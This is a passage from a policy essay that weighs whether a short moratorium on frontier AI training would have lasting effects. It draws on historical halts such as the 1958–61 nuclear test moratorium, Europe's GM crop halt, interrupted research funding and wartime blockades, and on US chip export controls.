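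The Berlin crisis best explains the timing. The U.S. Department of State's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the first week of the tests, describes growing technical reasons to test, above all for missile defences, but concludes that the final decision came when milder displays of force had failed to move the West on Berlin. The estimate dates that decision to late July, but Wellerstein reports that Premier Nikita Khrushchev had already told his weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume in the autumn. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, objected that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev later claimed that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume, so the participants disagreed about how much technical demand there was.

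The Soviet Union could do so much so quickly because it drew on earlier work. Its engineers built the largest bomb ever exploded, at 50 megatons, in less than four months after the July meeting. They used a casing left over from a project cancelled in the 1950s and a more efficient design principle that they had first tested in February 1958, before the halt. This is an example of overhang, although a scientist at a rival laboratory dismissed the bomb as merely bigger and heavier.

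The backlog did not last long. Scoville believed that the Soviets had tested everything they had and would need at least six to nine months to prepare anything else. Yet they carried out even more tests in 1962, so the moratorium backlog can explain only part of the surge. A more intense arms race seems to explain the rest.

By then, Seaborg thought, the Soviets had caught up with the United States in certain aspects of thermonuclear weapons and perhaps overtaken it. A country that stores up designs and restarts first can gain on its rival even if both stopped for the same length of time.

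### The treaty of 1963

Less than two years after testing resumed, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public concern about radioactive fallout from the resumed tests. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) also mentions the Cuban missile crisis. The surge in testing may therefore have helped to produce a lasting limit, which three years of negotiation during the halt had failed to do.

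The treaty changed where countries tested more than how often. From 1964 to 1970 the United States averaged 45 tests a year, all underground, compared with 32 in 1957. Testing underground required better methods. In late 1961 Seaborg had doubted that engineers could use vertical holes for explosions much above 20 kilotons, and after one test they had to dig for almost two months to get a good sample.

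The US military supported the treaty on condition that the country stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The government set aside aircraft and trained crews, but as a return to such tests came to seem unlikely, the programme lost money to more urgent work and had in effect ended by 1975. A country can preserve its ability to restart during a halt of a few years, but it has less reason to pay for this as the halt goes on.

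### Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from October 1998 to May 2004, although no law required the halt. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Those rules came into force in 2004, and the European Commission then approved a GM sweetcorn, though only for import as food.

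Research fell sharply during the halt. Researchers at the Commission found in 2003 that applications for field trials had dropped by about three quarters since 1998, and that about three in five companies they surveyed had cancelled GM projects. Trials recovered somewhat later in the decade, but not to their old level, and then dwindled again.

Companies also kept leaving after approvals resumed. Syngenta announced in 2004 that it would move its British GM research to North Carolina. In 2010 the German company BASF won approval to grow a GM potato in the EU, but two years later it stopped selling the potato there and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina. Monsanto withdrew most of its pending applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013. In 2015 the EU let each member country ban the cultivation of GM crops, and more than half did.

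Planting did not recover either. The only GM crop that European farmers now grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the halt. Spain grows most of it, and the Spanish area peaked at about 137,000 hectares in 2013 before falling by more than half. Worldwide, the area planted with GM crops grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. European farmers could have used seeds and methods that companies had developed elsewhere, so the technology itself did not hold them back.

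European shoppers and supermarkets were already rejecting GM food when the halt began, and governments acted partly because of that hostility, so the halt did not cause all of this. Without it, companies might have gained more approvals and still found few buyers. National bans and slow decisions then replaced the formal halt, so in practice it hardly ended.

Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, has given European crop research a second chance. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the bloc's strict GM rules also covered gene-edited crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to exempt many plants with limited edits from most of those rules, but to keep the rules for older kinds of GM crops. If Europe's researchers return, many will therefore work on a different technology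 from the one the halt interrupted, more than 25 years after the halt began.

### What built up, and who still wanted it

| Case | What built up during the halt | Demand afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Jet engines | A few enthusiasts | Two fast years, short of the old trend |
| US warships | Better aircraft | Much higher because of war | A huge wartime expansion |
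| Soviet nuclear tests | Bomb designs and some parts | Higher because of Berlin | A surge within days |
| US nuclear tests | Designs, but test sites decayed | Higher because of Soviet tests | A weak start, then a surge in 1962 |
| European GM crops | Seeds and methods developed abroad | Low | No return to the old path |

Activity did not rebound just because inputs had accumulated during a pause. European farmers had access to better seeds after 2004 than before 1998, but few governments or shoppers wanted them to use those seeds. Activity surged where a rival or an enemy made the technology more urgent. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and in the three military cases a war or crisis would probably have increased activity even without an earlier limit.

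Frontier AI resembles nuclear testing more than European crops, because chips and ideas would build up during a short halt, and companies and governments would still be competing when it ended. AI would become more like the crops if a serious accident turned customers and voters against it, because investors might then stay away after the government lifted the halt.

### The halts that history forgets

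Famous moratoriums are a biased sample. People remember the one that ended with a 50-megaton bomb, but may largely forget one that ended quietly. Databases of technological progress mostly cover technologies that succeeded, so they are likely to omit any that never recovered from a ban. Both biases make rebounds look more common than they are. Secret programmes have the opposite effect, because recoveries that governments hide are missing from the record.

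One remedy is to list every halt in a field before looking at what followed. The Acronym Institute's table makes this possible for nuclear testing, because it covers every year and its notes record pauses that few people remember:

- Britain paused from 1965 to 1974 and never carried out more than three tests a year afterwards.
- The Soviet Union stopped alone from August 1985 to February 1987. It had carried out 27 tests in 1984, and it carried out 23 in the rest of 1987 and 16 in 1988.
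- France paused from April 1992 until 1995. It had carried out six tests a year before the pause, and it carried out six more in total before stopping for good in January 1996.

Only the halt of 1958 to 1961 led to a surge in nuclear testing. After its pause in the 1980s, the Soviet Union resumed testing at about its old rate and did not make up the missed tests. Its relations with the United States were improving at the time.

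A list of halts that ended also leaves out any still in force. In 1992 the US Congress suspended nuclear testing for nine months, and successive presidents extended the suspension. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which the Arms Control Association reviewed in October 2025, dates the last US test to 23 September 1992.

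## Studies of researchers whose work was interrupted

When the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, no comparable laboratory kept testing, so nobody can measure how the halt affected the designers or their work. Economists have since found several natural experiments, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, in which an interruption affected some researchers but not similar ones. None of the four best studies concerns AI, but they measure effects that histories of moratoriums can usually describe only through anecdotes.

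### Four interruptions and their comparison groups

The shortest interruptions studied are gaps in funding from the R01, NIH's main research grant. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and a laboratory that wins a renewal sometimes has to wait for the new money. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues used tax records to compare people in laboratories that waited more than 30 days with people in laboratories whose money arrived on time. Every laboratory eventually won its renewal, and half of the late grants arrived within 88 days.

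Limits on stem cell funding lasted much longer. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still study new lines with private or state money. This was the first federal funding for such work, but many scientists had expected fewer conditions. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 core works in the field and compared American output with that of other countries. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a gene-silencing technique that also had its breakthrough in 1998 but was not affected by the policy.

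Two historical studies examine researchers who lost contact with each other rather than funding. *Bar Talk* (Andrews 2021) uses the bans on alcohol that American states adopted before national Prohibition. Many of the craftsmen and mechanics who filed patents met in saloons after work. When a state went dry, counties that had allowed saloons lost them, while little changed in counties that had already banned them.

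*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the First World War and the boycott that followed, in which Allied scientists shut out colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926. It compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with those whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists.

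| Interruption | Fall against the comparison group | Recovery | What did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late NIH grants | 3 percentage points more people without a US job | None within five years | Earnings, and many trainees' research careers |
| Stem cell funding limits from 2001 | 59% less output in 2002–03 | No clear gap by 2007 | Some of the output of less prominent institutions |
| State alcohol bans | 8% to 18% fewer patents a year | Within four to six years | Old partnerships between inventors |
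| War and boycott, 1914 to 1926 | About 33% fewer papers | None by 1930 | The productivity of scientists who had relied on enemy research |

The limits on stem cell funding and the alcohol bans were still in force when output recovered, so those recoveries show that people found ways around the restrictions. They are weak evidence of what happens when a restriction ends. The late grants eventually arrived and the boycott ended, but the people affected had not caught up by the end of either study.

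The findings may differ because the studies measure different things. Tham et al. and Iaria et al. follow individuals, while Furman et al. and Andrews count the output of a whole country or county. Newcomers can restore that output, so a field can recover even if many of the people whose work stopped never do.

### How output recovered

American stem cell research fell to about half its expected level in 2001 and to a low of about 40% in 2003. It began to recover in 2004, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from the expected level.

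The 25 leading American universities accounted for much of the recovery. Their output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while output at other American institutions had only partly recovered by 2007. The leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. State funding came later. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

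American scientists also got around the limits by collaborating with foreign scientists. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not in later years, while papers by Americans alone declined more. Some foreign partners worked under looser rules and could study cell lines that were ineligible for American federal funding.

American research returned to its expected rate but did not make up for the missing papers. If every year counts equally, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to nearly three years of expected output. To make up that loss, American researchers would have had to exceed their expected share, which they had only just regained when the data ended.

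The loss to science was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many laboratories could switch to animal or adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, and Furman and colleagues do not count that work as a replacement. Their method would also miss Americans' new lines of research that did not build on the core papers. Foreign scientists may have taken up some of the work Americans dropped, which would widen the measured gap without any loss to the field.

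Patenting recovered in a similar way after the alcohol bans. It fell most in the first three years, before inventors found other places to meet. In Andrews's main sample, patents fell by about 12% on average over the six years after a ban, a total loss of roughly nine months' worth of patents. Again, no later surge made up for the loss.

Several details suggest that lost conversation caused the fall in patenting. Women rarely went to saloons, and their patenting did not decline. Counties with more restaurant workers, and so presumably more places to meet, lost fewer patents. Accounting for changes in alcohol consumption, estimated from deaths from liver disease, made almost no difference to the result. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, Andrews also reports that patenting did not fall where voters rejected a ban, so growing hostility to alcohol does not seem to explain the decline.

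The inventors whose patenting recovered were working with different partners. Patents by pairs who had worked together before the ban fell by about 6.5% and showed no sign of returning, although the estimates are imprecise when Andrews splits the six years in half. Inventors also moved away from the types of patent that had been most common in their county. The new patents were no worse by the available measures of quality. The ban seems to have had a more lasting effect on who worked together and what they worked on than on how much they invented.

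### Who left, and why they stayed away

A laboratory that depends on a single R01 grant may be unable to pay its staff when funding is late. Even without a delay, about 12% of the people in such laboratories had no job in the United States five years after the old grant expired. A delay raised that share by about three percentage points. Tham and colleagues estimate that about half of these additional people left the country permanently, because they do not appear in the 2020 census. Nearly nine in ten of them published less.

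Delays hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most, making them six percentage points more likely to have no US job. About 70% of those who lost US employment because of a delay left the country. Professors, who often have permanent contracts, showed no clear change in employment.

Among people who kept working in the United States, those from laboratories with delayed funding earned about 20% less over the next five years than those from laboratories funded promptly. Better-paid jobs in industry did not make up for the disruption. People from the delayed laboratories also moved between universities more often, which Tham and colleagues interpret as a sign of less stable careers.

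Some of the early departures would have happened anyway. A delay immediately lowered the chance that someone worked at an American university by five percentage points, but the gap closed within about two years as people in the comparison group also left. For laboratories of eight people, that is two additional early departures for every five laboratories. This may be a serious loss for a small team, but it is far from a collapse. The study follows people instead of projects, so it does not show how much research the laboratories lost.

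Funding delays of more than 90 days did no more measurable harm than delays of 30 to 90 days, probably because laboratories don't know when the money will come, or whether it will come at all, so people start looking for other jobs immediately. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already moved to a new job by the time the grant arrived. If staff have no protection, shortening a halt may do little to limit the damage to their careers.

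The same delays had no detectable effect on employment in laboratories with more than one R01, which could pay salaries from another grant until the renewal arrived. Laboratories with a single grant faced the same kind of delay, so this is strong evidence that the harm came from the loss of pay and security rather than from the interruption to research itself.

Scientists in the First World War usually kept their university posts but lost access to new research. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days by 1917, and still around 100 in the early 1920s. American biochemists' output fell by about a third compared with that of American biologists.

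By 1927 the journal was arriving almost as quickly as before the war. Yet scientists who had relied on enemy research were still publishing less, relative to the comparison group, when the data ended in 1930. Those who had relied on foreign research from their own side had a smaller, temporary fall. Access to the very best work seems to have mattered most, because the loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

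The war disrupted science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues find similar results when they leave out chemists, the group most involved in making weapons. Scientists who had relied on enemy research were also no more likely to die than others. The larger problem for a comparison with an AI moratorium is that the break lasted 12 years, a large part of a career, and the data cover only four years after it ended. A halt of a few months would give researchers much less time to lose touch with their field.

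### The American grant cuts of 2025

The US government interrupted research much more widely in 2025, when agencies screened grants for subjects the administration opposed and terminated some of them. NIH also suspended gain-of-function projects that year. The cuts affected some fields and universities more than others, so researchers should eventually be able to make good comparisons between them, but only early results are available so far.

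*Science under Threat?* (2026) has the most useful design. It compares American economists with British ones, and economists at universities that rely heavily on federal money with those elsewhere. American economists wrote fewer papers on the targeted subjects after the screening began. Total American output also fell relative to British output, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the fall was real.

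The decline relative to Britain was concentrated in higher-ranked American departments. In the later years of the stem cell limits, by contrast, leading universities recovered best, though they took several years to replace the lost money. Economists also need less equipment than biologists, so their move away from the targeted subjects may reflect caution more than an inability to do the work.

Government statistics can overstate such changes. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how NIH's reviews of existing grants changed what the government counts as research on minority health. As its title suggests, a project can be dropped from a category without losing its funding, so a fall in the official total does not by itself show that researchers stopped or changed subject.

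The effect on publications will also take time to appear. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) followed older grants over many years and found that only about a third of NIH grants produce at least half of their papers within two years of starting. Many papers that the terminated grants would have supported are not yet due. It is too early to know how many people who lost their funding will return, since Tham and colleagues had to follow people for five years to tell temporary departures from lasting ones.

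### What would carry over to AI companies

Large AI companies resemble the laboratories with several grants, because they could keep paying researchers and running their data centres during a halt. The NIH evidence therefore suggests that a halt of a few months would force few people out of a large company if the company could still sell its existing products.

A start-up with no product that needs its next round of investment is closer to a laboratory with one grant. If investors wait to see whether the halt will end, the start-up may have to dismiss people within weeks, and they may have found other jobs by the time it can resume. The surviving companies could hire them, which would keep their skills in the field but concentrate it in fewer companies. If the halt covered only one country, some would probably go abroad. In the NIH study, nearly all the foreign-born researchers whom delays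 pushed out of US employment left the country, although the numbers were small and the estimate is uncertain.

Researchers who want to train frontier models might leave for a company or country outside the halt, even if their employer keeps them on the payroll. The NIH study is little help here, because a late grant at one laboratory did not stop the rest of the field from doing the same kind of work. A joint halt would remove much of the reason to move.

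Companies could also lose tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and rarely write down. None of the four studies measures it directly. Companies lose this knowledge when people change employers, but it can also weaken when a team breaks up inside a company. For example, some of the researchers Anthropic is moving to safety work may never return to their old teams. Andrews's results suggest that such changes can last even when people keep their jobs, and a lasting change may be part of Anthropic's purpose.

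An ordinary training halt would disrupt conversation less than the closing of the saloons did, because colleagues would still meet every day and could discuss experiments they were not allowed to run. It would be more likely to reduce contact between companies or countries, especially if governments enforced it with secrecy rules or restrictions on foreign staff. The wartime study suggests that those who had relied most on outside research would then lose the most, and these could include Chinese developers who learn from American models.

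The more a halt covers, the fewer ways researchers have to continue their work. American stem cell researchers could turn to donors or foreign partners because the policy restricted only one source of money. Similarly, an AI rule that limited only rented computing power would favour companies with their own chips. A joint halt by every frontier developer would remove such alternatives.

A halt could also discourage people from entering the field, and paying existing staff would not prevent that. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells: "I'm limiting my effort in this field". Gage already had a laboratory, but work on human embryonic cells required private money, separate equipment and new staff. Someone choosing a first research topic would have had even less reason to take on those requirements.

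Uncertainty alone may have held back stem cell research. American output had already halved in 2001, although the policy was not announced until August and papers usually took at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to doubt about what the new president would decide. Andrews found no comparable effect from failed votes to ban alcohol, perhaps because inventors could keep meeting in saloons until a ban took effect. Stem cell researchers, by contrast, had to commit money and years of work in advance.

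People entering AI make similar commitments when they choose a doctoral topic or found a company, so an open-ended moratorium could deter them even if it proved short. A fixed end date would help only if they believed it and did not expect another halt soon afterwards. But American stem cell research recovered while the restrictions were still in force, which suggests that this caution can fade when a field is attractive enough. AI offers much larger financial rewards, so a single halt of a few months would probably deter few people for long.

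## Studies of technologies redirected by a temporary restriction

Researchers who keep their jobs during a halt will turn to whatever work it still allows. Whether they go back afterwards depends partly on how far the new work has progressed. Inventors tend to improve technologies that others have already improved, because the customers, suppliers and know-how are in place. A technology with an early lead can therefore keep attracting research long after the event that caused the lead. Economists call this path dependence, and it is the main reason to think a short restriction could permanently change a technology's direction.

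### A model in which a temporary push lasts

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, ask whether a government could use a temporary subsidy to move research permanently from fossil fuels to clean energy. Their model works like this:

1. Each scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty technology. A scientist who succeeds makes a machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profits for one period.
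2. The same percentage improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good and has a large market, which favours the more advanced technology. But the output of the less advanced technology is scarcer and sells at a higher price, which pulls some research the other way.
3. If buyers switch easily between clean and dirty energy, the higher price is too weak to offset the leader's advantages. Research goes to the more advanced technology, and its lead grows.
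4. A large enough subsidy moves scientists to clean technology. Clean machines improve while dirty ones stand still.
5. Once clean machines are about as good as dirty ones, clean research pays better without help, and the government can end the subsidy.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. Let r be the productivity of clean machines divided by that of dirty machines. If a third of income goes to machines, as the paper assumes, clean research earns roughly r^(2(ε−1)/3) times as much as dirty research.

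Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones and ε is 3. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so the subsidy has to multiply its profits by about 2.5. If clean technology then improves by 2% a year, the growth rate in the paper's simulations, it catches up with dirty technology after ln 2 / ln 1.02, or 35 years. If the government ended the subsidy after six months, clean machines would be 50.5% as productive as dirty ones, and the scientists would all return to dirty research.

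When ε is 1, r drops out of the formula, so past progress doesn't affect the direction of research, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on that direction. When ε is below 1, the two technologies complement each other, so research shifts to whichever is behind and the earlier division of effort returns. Even a lasting shift in research may not displace dirty technology. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, scientists keep working on clean technology, but dirty energy use keeps growing with the economy.

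A temporary intervention can therefore need to last decades. In simulations where all research moves to clean technology immediately, clean sources take 30 years to supply 90% of energy inputs when ε is 10, and more than a century when ε is 3. Delay lengthens the intervention because dirty technology keeps improving. In the example above, ten more years of dirty research would add ten years to the subsidy.

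### The blockade that moved French cotton spinning

Napoleon's attempt to keep British goods out of Europe gave economists a way to study temporary protection. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning first, and French mills struggled to compete with its yarn. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses regional differences in the blockade's effectiveness. It worked much better in northern Europe than in the south, where smugglers could bring goods in through Spain and the Mediterranean.

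Juhász calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815. The average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055. Between 1803 and 1812, mechanised spinning capacity in the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where the route had lengthened most. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, showed no such pattern.

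The new geography of spinning outlasted the wars. Each additional spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three additional spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The whole industry grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the sheltered departments roughly kept their head start, while spinning almost disappeared in the south. The exact number of additional spindles is uncertain, because differences in shelter predict spinning capacity only moderately well in the smaller post-war sample. The benefit to the wider local economy faded sooner. Departments with more spinning had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but Juhász finds no clear difference from 1896 onwards.

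In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) objects that French protection was hardly temporary, because France banned British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, French cotton spinners still produced only about 40% as much per worker as British ones. However, the ban covered every French region, so it can't explain why the industry stayed in the north.

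Juhász's results are good evidence that about a decade of protection from competition can determine which regions lead an industry, but weaker evidence that the protected industry can then outcompete the original leader. Although France became a net exporter of cotton goods, its mills did not have to face British competition at home.

### The cotton shortage that redirected British inventors

During the American Civil War of 1861 to 1865, the North blockaded Southern ports and cut off Britain's main source of raw cotton. The American South had supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton in 1860 and India 17%, but India's share rose to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, and its small seeds were hard to remove without damaging the fibres.

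In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) counted British patents for the three kinds of machine that mattered most for these problems: gins, which remove seeds, and two types of machine that loosen and clean the fibres. During the war, these patents roughly tripled relative to patents for 19 other cotton-preparation and spinning technologies. Patents whose owners later paid to renew them also increased, so at least some of the new inventions had value.

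The machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 but only 16% to 18% by 1866–68. Indian cotton also recovered its old price relative to American cotton by 1863, although Indian cotton had become far more plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton became more plentiful too, but their relative prices stayed low. Each had supplied only about 3% of imports before the war, and they attracted little invention.

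The temporary shortage left behind better machines but did not permanently change what inventors worked on. Before the war, patents for the three kinds of machine equalled 4% to 6% of the number in the other categories. That figure passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867. The effects on the market lasted longer, with Indian cotton keeping its higher relative price until about 1874.

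### What made a change last

Both industries already had a usable alternative when the restriction began. Northern France had some mechanised mills, and British merchants knew how to buy Indian cotton. An alternative also has to be large enough to be worth improving, as the Brazilian and Egyptian varieties show.

Learning by doing helped make the French change last. Mill owners and workers learned to run the machines through practice, and their neighbours could copy or hire them. Firms in departments with more spindles in 1812 produced more per worker in 1840, which is consistent with local experience lowering later production costs. British machine makers also learned from practice. Dobson & Barlow, a large firm that had made no gins before the war, went through four designs in four years. But that experience did not keep inventors working on Indian cotton once American supplies recovered.

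The alternative technology also needs time to become competitive. French spinners had about a decade, and tariffs and bans then protected them from British competition for much longer. British inventors had four years of war and a few more of reduced American cotton supplies. They had reason to expect the shortage to last longer, because many people thought the South could not return to its old output without slavery. Improvements to existing machines came fastest, while patents for new gins did not peak until two or three years into the war. A halt with a credible end date six months away would give researchers much less reason to start again with a new approach.

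### What a halt to the largest training runs would favour

A halt to the largest AI training runs would make several other kinds of work relatively more attractive. Some of this work competes with large runs, and some makes large runs more valuable.

| Work the halt would favour | Relation to large training runs | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Make each large run more productive | The methods, which developers would use in larger runs |
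| Smaller or specialised models | Compete for some of the same customers | More research on them, if customers stayed |
| Safety techniques | More necessary as models become more capable | The knowledge, but less of the effort without continuing demand |

Smaller AI models are the closest equivalent to clean energy in Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model, because customers can often use one instead of a large model. The comparison is weaker for more efficient methods, because the earlier worked example multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, which implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. At that value, the theory does not predict that researchers will stay away from large runs after the halt.

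Most customers do not see safety techniques as a substitute for capability. A company might keep more researchers on safety after a halt if regulators or buyers required it, but the experience gained during the halt would not by itself make safety work more profitable than building a better model.

AI improves much faster than energy technology, so an alternative could catch up much sooner. The times below assume that the leading approach does not improve, while the alternative improves either 2% a year, as in the energy example, or threefold a year, as in the worked example for AI algorithms.

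| Alternative's starting level, compared with the leader | Time to catch up at 2% a year | Time to catch up at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 35 years | 7.6 months |
| 10% | 116 years | 2.1 years |

By this calculation, a six-month halt could shift research towards an alternative only if the alternative started at 58% or more of the leader's level. For a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August, it would have to start at 96% or more.

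Even these figures are generous, because large training runs could be more tempting after the halt than before it. If chips kept arriving, the compute available for the next run would double in six months, while better algorithms would improve the alternative to large runs only 1.7-fold. A halt that also stopped the growth of compute would avoid this problem.

Knowledge also spreads more easily in AI than in the basic energy model, where improving fossil-fuel machines does not improve clean ones. Barnett notes that the original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's largest models, ran on a single machine with eight chips. Work on small systems can therefore help people build larger ones, whatever the researchers intended.

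### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

The closest AI evidence comes from US export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research then shifted, relative to other countries' research, towards ways to save compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few of their parameters.

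Chinese developers also turned more to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Around major US policy announcements, the average number of weekly forks (copies that developers make to modify the code) rose by 0.143 per Chinese language-model project, compared with 0.012 per American project. The increase was largest around controls that directly restricted compute.

The timing fits the idea that scarcity redirected research, but Jin and colleagues describe an association rather than a proven effect. The Chinese government had encouraged open and collaborative development since 2015, and interest in cheaper models was already growing. Jin and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in just under two years from late 2022. Developers evidently had strong reasons to look for efficiency even without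 a restriction.

According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800 chips, a version that Nvidia made for China, and found better ways to divide training among them to compensate for their limited bandwidth. Its engineers addressed the particular weakness of the input they could get, as British inventors did when they improved machines for Indian cotton.

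Evidence from chip companies supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor firms in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. More patents do not necessarily mean better chips, and the study does not show how AI developers would respond to a halt.

The US chip controls resemble the Napoleonic blockade more than a joint halt, because they shelter Chinese chip makers from a stronger foreign rival, as the H20 episode also did. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász cautions that arguments for such protection apply only to countries behind the technological frontier. The arguments therefore fit Huawei better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Because the United States still restricts its most advanced chips, nobody yet knows whether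 Chinese researchers would keep their new priorities if they could buy as many as they wanted.

### Whether more efficient methods would shorten the delay

Efficiency gains could offset part of a halt's effect or even outweigh it. A company that expects twice as much compute for its next training run looks for improvements that work well at that size. If it had only the same compute as before, it might try more radical ideas that it had neglected, and some of these might work in large models too. Barnett also expects strong limits to shift research towards methods that need less compute to develop.

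The main reason for doubt is that efficient methods are already worth a lot of money, so companies have probably found most of the easy ones. The easiest new gains under a limit might also help only small models, in which case developers would have little use for them once large runs resumed.

In the worked example, suppose a six-month halt to large runs focused researchers so well that they made nine months' worth of normal algorithmic progress. If all of that progress carried over to large models, the next run would put the field about 1.3 months ahead of where it would have been without the halt. If the lack of large experiments instead limited researchers to three months' worth of progress, the field would end up about 1.3 months behind.

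A halt to all capability research would leave less room for such gains, but companies could still make their existing models cheaper to run. The open-source program vLLM, for example, manages a model's memory so that the same chips can handle two to four times as much work at a similar speed. Some of these improvements would also speed up RL training after the halt.

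## Whether a first moratorium makes later limits easier or harder

A six-month halt could have little lasting effect on AI progress and still affect whether governments can slow AI again when models are more dangerous. Later limits might be easier if the halt leaves officials with working inspections and a rival who takes them seriously, or harder if it leaves companies hostile and the public thinking the halt was pointless.

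### What a short halt could build

Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A first halt would force officials to decide which training runs count, who may inspect a data centre, and what a company must demonstrate before it restarts, and they could reuse those decisions next time. Such arrangements can last. The biosafety committees that followed Asilomar outlived most of the rules they were set up to enforce.

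Practice also exposes faults. If an automatic shutdown is going to fail, as OpenAI's did in September, a government would rather find out in a drill than in an emergency. Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because it lets a company practise pacing.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause soon mainly for diplomatic reasons. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. An early pause would buy time to negotiate one and "signal seriousness to China". If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

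A gesture like this is convincing only if it requires a large sacrifice, because a government that meant to keep racing could also make a small one. A full halt to American AI research would be a large sacrifice, since it would use up the American lead. But the fallback plan gives China a reason to stall. Chinese developers would keep catching up during the talks, so if the Chinese government doubted the value of a deal, it could wait to see how long the American halt lasted.

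### Whether one company's restraint spreads

Amodei expects competition to spread good practice, which Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those employers almost always take more interest in the practice. The effect is stronger for a leading company, although Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

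Embedded evaluators are a possible example. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence. He adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much recruits value it.

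The safeguards that companies adopted in 2026 don't settle whether a first moratorium makes later limits easier or harder. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI introduced monitoring that can pause a model automatically, Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. But two companies with the same problem can arrive at the same solution independently. Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before OpenAI's first incident.

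### How a first pause could use up support

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If developers ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility. A campaign can also provoke AI companies and officials into playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers.

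Badly designed rules could also produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. Rules could push development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or into military programmes if they exempted national security.

Several of these costs would arise only if the pause failed, as supporters of a pause can point out. But a government's first attempt is the most likely to have gaps, so the assessment should include the possibility of failure.

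The 2023 open letter is a partial test of the claim about credibility. The leading companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet Altman and Hassabis, who had not signed it, supported Amodei's call three years later, so the unheeded warning evidently did not rule out later support. However, nobody had to endure a pause in 2023, so the letter provides little evidence about the resentment that a real one might cause.

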